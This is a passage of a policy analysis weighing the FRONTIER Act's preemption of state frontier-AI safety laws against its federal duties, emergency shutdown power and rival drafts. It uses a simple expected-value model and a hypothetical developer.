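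The bill goes to level 5 for emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. California's proposed shutdown power is milder in one respect, because a judge could suspend the order at once.

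These provisions increase F. They also reduce v for a state shutdown power, since the federal government would already have one. But a state release standard would keep most of its value, because a model can be unreasonably dangerous long before a catastrophe is imminent.

### What states would lose under section 9(b)

In exchange, section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of law the clause is aimed at. States would therefore lose most of what they have enacted at levels 1 to 3. Auditing and verification also includes any certification or approval a state requires before release, so a state could not license models.

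It is less clear whether a state could still set a safety standard. On a literal reading, a state could ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as in SB 1047, or order a model to be shut down, because neither is a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Trahan's summary supports that reading, since it describes the preemption as matching the functions that the federal law takes over.

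A company would have two good arguments against a state shutdown order. The first is that the order conflicts with the federal emergency power, and courts can find such a conflict even where a statute doesn't mention it. The second rests on the bill's savings clauses, under which states may still enforce general laws, protect minors, control their own purchases of AI and regulate how businesses use it. But the clause on use applies only if the state imposes no substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A judge might infer from this that Congress wanted to leave those subjects to the federal government.

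A state standard that survived in court would also be harder to enforce. California could not require Northlight to hire a tester or hand over test results, although its attorney general could receive some of the federal reports. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that courts uphold a state standard, and that a standard without state testing keeps 60 percent of its value. With p at 0.6, the expected loss from the ceiling falls from 3.6 points to about 2.5, roughly equal to the gain. Whether the trade is worth making could therefore depend on the exact wording of section 9(b).

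The savings clauses also matter politically because they protect many of the laws that child-safety groups and unions care about, which makes those groups more likely to stay out of the fight, as Leicht predicted.

The new clause drops the June draft's three-year limit and has no end date. If the example's figures are values per year, and each year brings a 15 percent chance that some state enacts the first standard, then the chance that one exists rises from 15 percent after one year to 39 percent after three. The average over those three years is about 27 percent, below the break-even point of 42 percent. Over ten years the average is about 55 percent, so a trade worth making for three years may not be worth making permanently.

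### Federal duties that may start late or never

Brad Carson, who helps lead the political network Public First, raised another objection as president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). He pointed out that preemption would take effect immediately, while the federal system of outside verifiers would take years to set up. He also worried that courts would apply the clause to laws that protect patients and consumers.

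The bill's deadlines partly support him. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, California would have to stop enforcing its framework requirement that day, but developers would have until March 2028 to publish the frameworks required by federal law. A federal channel for incident reports might not open until late August 2027. The ordinary compliance audit would be due about two months after Illinois's audits begin, which is a small loss. But the duty to hire a verifier would not start until a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one.

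If the department never licensed a verifier, that duty would never begin, and section 9(b) would prevent states from requiring one of their own. This is a real possibility, because Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns, according to Bullock. Lutnick's department would also write the minimum requirements for frameworks, and only he could issue an emergency order.

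The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) anticipates the complaint about weak federal enforcement. It compares the June draft to the Clean Air Act and argues that because state attorneys general would share enforcement, "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". The July bill keeps this feature. A state attorney general who opted in could sue Northlight for failing to follow its framework and seek the same daily penalties as the federal government.

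That helps with duties that already exist, but a state can't license a federal verifier, write a federal rule or issue an emergency order. The Justice Department could also halt a state's case by filing its own over the same violations. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

F may be negative if the federal law is badly run, because it would still have displaced state laws. Suppose the Commerce Department is equally likely to do its job, making F 2.5, or to do very little, making F −1. The expected value of F is then 0.75, and the break-even p drops to about 0.13. An advocate who distrusts the department should therefore refuse the trade even if they think a state standard is unlikely.

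### Trahan's floor, and why companies may not want it

On November 19 Trahan published a summary of her rewrite, which turns section 9(b) into a floor. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

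In the example, F stays at 2.5 and the loss from preemption falls nearly to zero whatever p is, because California could still set its own standard while the federal duties applied everywhere else.

Some risk to state laws remains, because much depends on how courts decide which law is more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) also raises this question. If a court compared whole statutes, a state law with a strict release standard but weak audit rules might lose to the federal one. If it compared them clause by clause, the release standard would be more likely to survive. A federal law could also make state legislators feel that the problem had been dealt with, which would lower p even if no state law were displaced.

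Companies have much less to gain from a floor, because it preserves the strict state laws they most want to avoid. Matt Schruers, who runs the trade association CCIA, told the same panel as Fiefia that the important question is "do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" He warned that inconsistent rules are especially hard on small businesses and might lead some services to leave a state. His argument is stronger for laws on online services in general than for frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to very large developers.

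CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so even if it were right, a ceiling on frontier safety rules would produce only part of the benefit.

A floor could still benefit companies. The three state laws already let developers satisfy some duties by following an equivalent federal rule, so a good federal law might reduce duplicate paperwork. The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which, Bullock explains, in practice forced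 the company to withdraw it from the public. A company might accept a floor in exchange for that limit on federal power, if the rewritten bill keeps it.

A floor may not win enough political support to become law. Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump, who has pushed for a ceiling, could veto the bill. Suppose a ceiling has a 50 percent chance of passing and a floor only 20 percent. If p is 0.3, the ceiling is worth 0.7 points once enacted and the floor 2.5. Multiplied by their chances of passing, those values fall to 0.35 and 0.5. Advocates should then work for the floor, unless its chance of passing is below 14 percent. If p is 0.6, the ceiling does harm, and its higher chance of passing increases the expected harm.

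### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's private draft would override some state laws in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act. In exchange, developers would have to accept outside evaluators, test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts.

Compared with the FRONTIER Act, the draft is weakest in its power to stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could use that power, and it would have to go to court first. Going to court protects companies against an arbitrary official, but it could take too long in an emergency. The draft's value to advocates depends heavily on whether its preemption clause would also displace a state release standard and whether that clause ever expires, neither of which is public.

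| Offer | What states would lose | For how long | Main federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 draft | All laws specifically regulating model development, including release standards | Three years | Published frameworks, incident reports and licensed auditors, which expire at the same time |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced in July | Rules on risk disclosure, audits, required approvals and incident reports, and possibly more | No end date | Minimum rules for frameworks, yearly audits, licensed verifiers for the largest developers, and emergency orders |
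| Trahan's November rewrite | Only rules less protective than the federal ones | Not yet published | Similar duties, with more on incidents and self-improving AI |
| Anthropic's draft | Some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Not public | Testing, published plans, outside evaluators, whistleblower protection and court-ordered blocks |

### Is catastrophic risk a matter for states?

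Many people think that states should leave frontier AI safety to Congress whatever the bargain, because a pathogen released with an AI model's help would spread across state lines. Fiefia told the December panel that states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still plans to bring back his frontier bill in Utah because Congress has not acted.

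Bullock also argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within ten years, perhaps within two, the government may need to intervene in complicated ways. Only the federal government has the experts, money and legal authority to do that. Because it can't build the necessary agency in a few months, Bullock thinks it should start now, even with a modest law.

Bullock's example is the Illinois audit requirement. The state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, and he expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements for audits. This is a strong reason to think F is large. The same doubt about state capacity applies to a standard set by California.

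But the argument supports a federal law more than a ceiling. Congress can create a capable agency and still let states go further, as it would under Trahan's floor. The case for a ceiling also depends on the claim that state rules would interfere with the agency's work. That is plausible for shutdown orders, because two governments might give Northlight conflicting instructions during an attack. It is less plausible for a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, because Northlight could obey it along with any federal rule now proposed.

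Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, suggested a compromise to the panel. Congress would find the strongest protections states have enacted and match them in federal law, and courts would set aside a state rule only where it directly conflicted with the federal one. Advocates would lose little under such a law, since p × k × v includes only what the federal law doesn't provide. But this approach relies on states acting first, and no state has yet enacted a release standard for Congress to match.

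Opponents of a trade worry most about what happens after the first federal law. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock also fears that Congress could lock in a framework that is good for 2026 but inadequate a few years later, since state laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones.

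Supporters reply that advocates may wait years for a perfect bill while the models improve. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect but could pass (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still in committee four months later.

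The urgency he describes is a good reason to accept a federal law with gaps but a poor reason to accept a permanent ceiling, because the faster the models improve, the sooner somebody will have to fill those gaps. A ceiling that lapsed if the Commerce Department missed its deadlines would address much of Carson's objection, and a fixed end date would address much of Bullock's. Companies would still get a period of uniform rules but would have to ask Congress to extend it.
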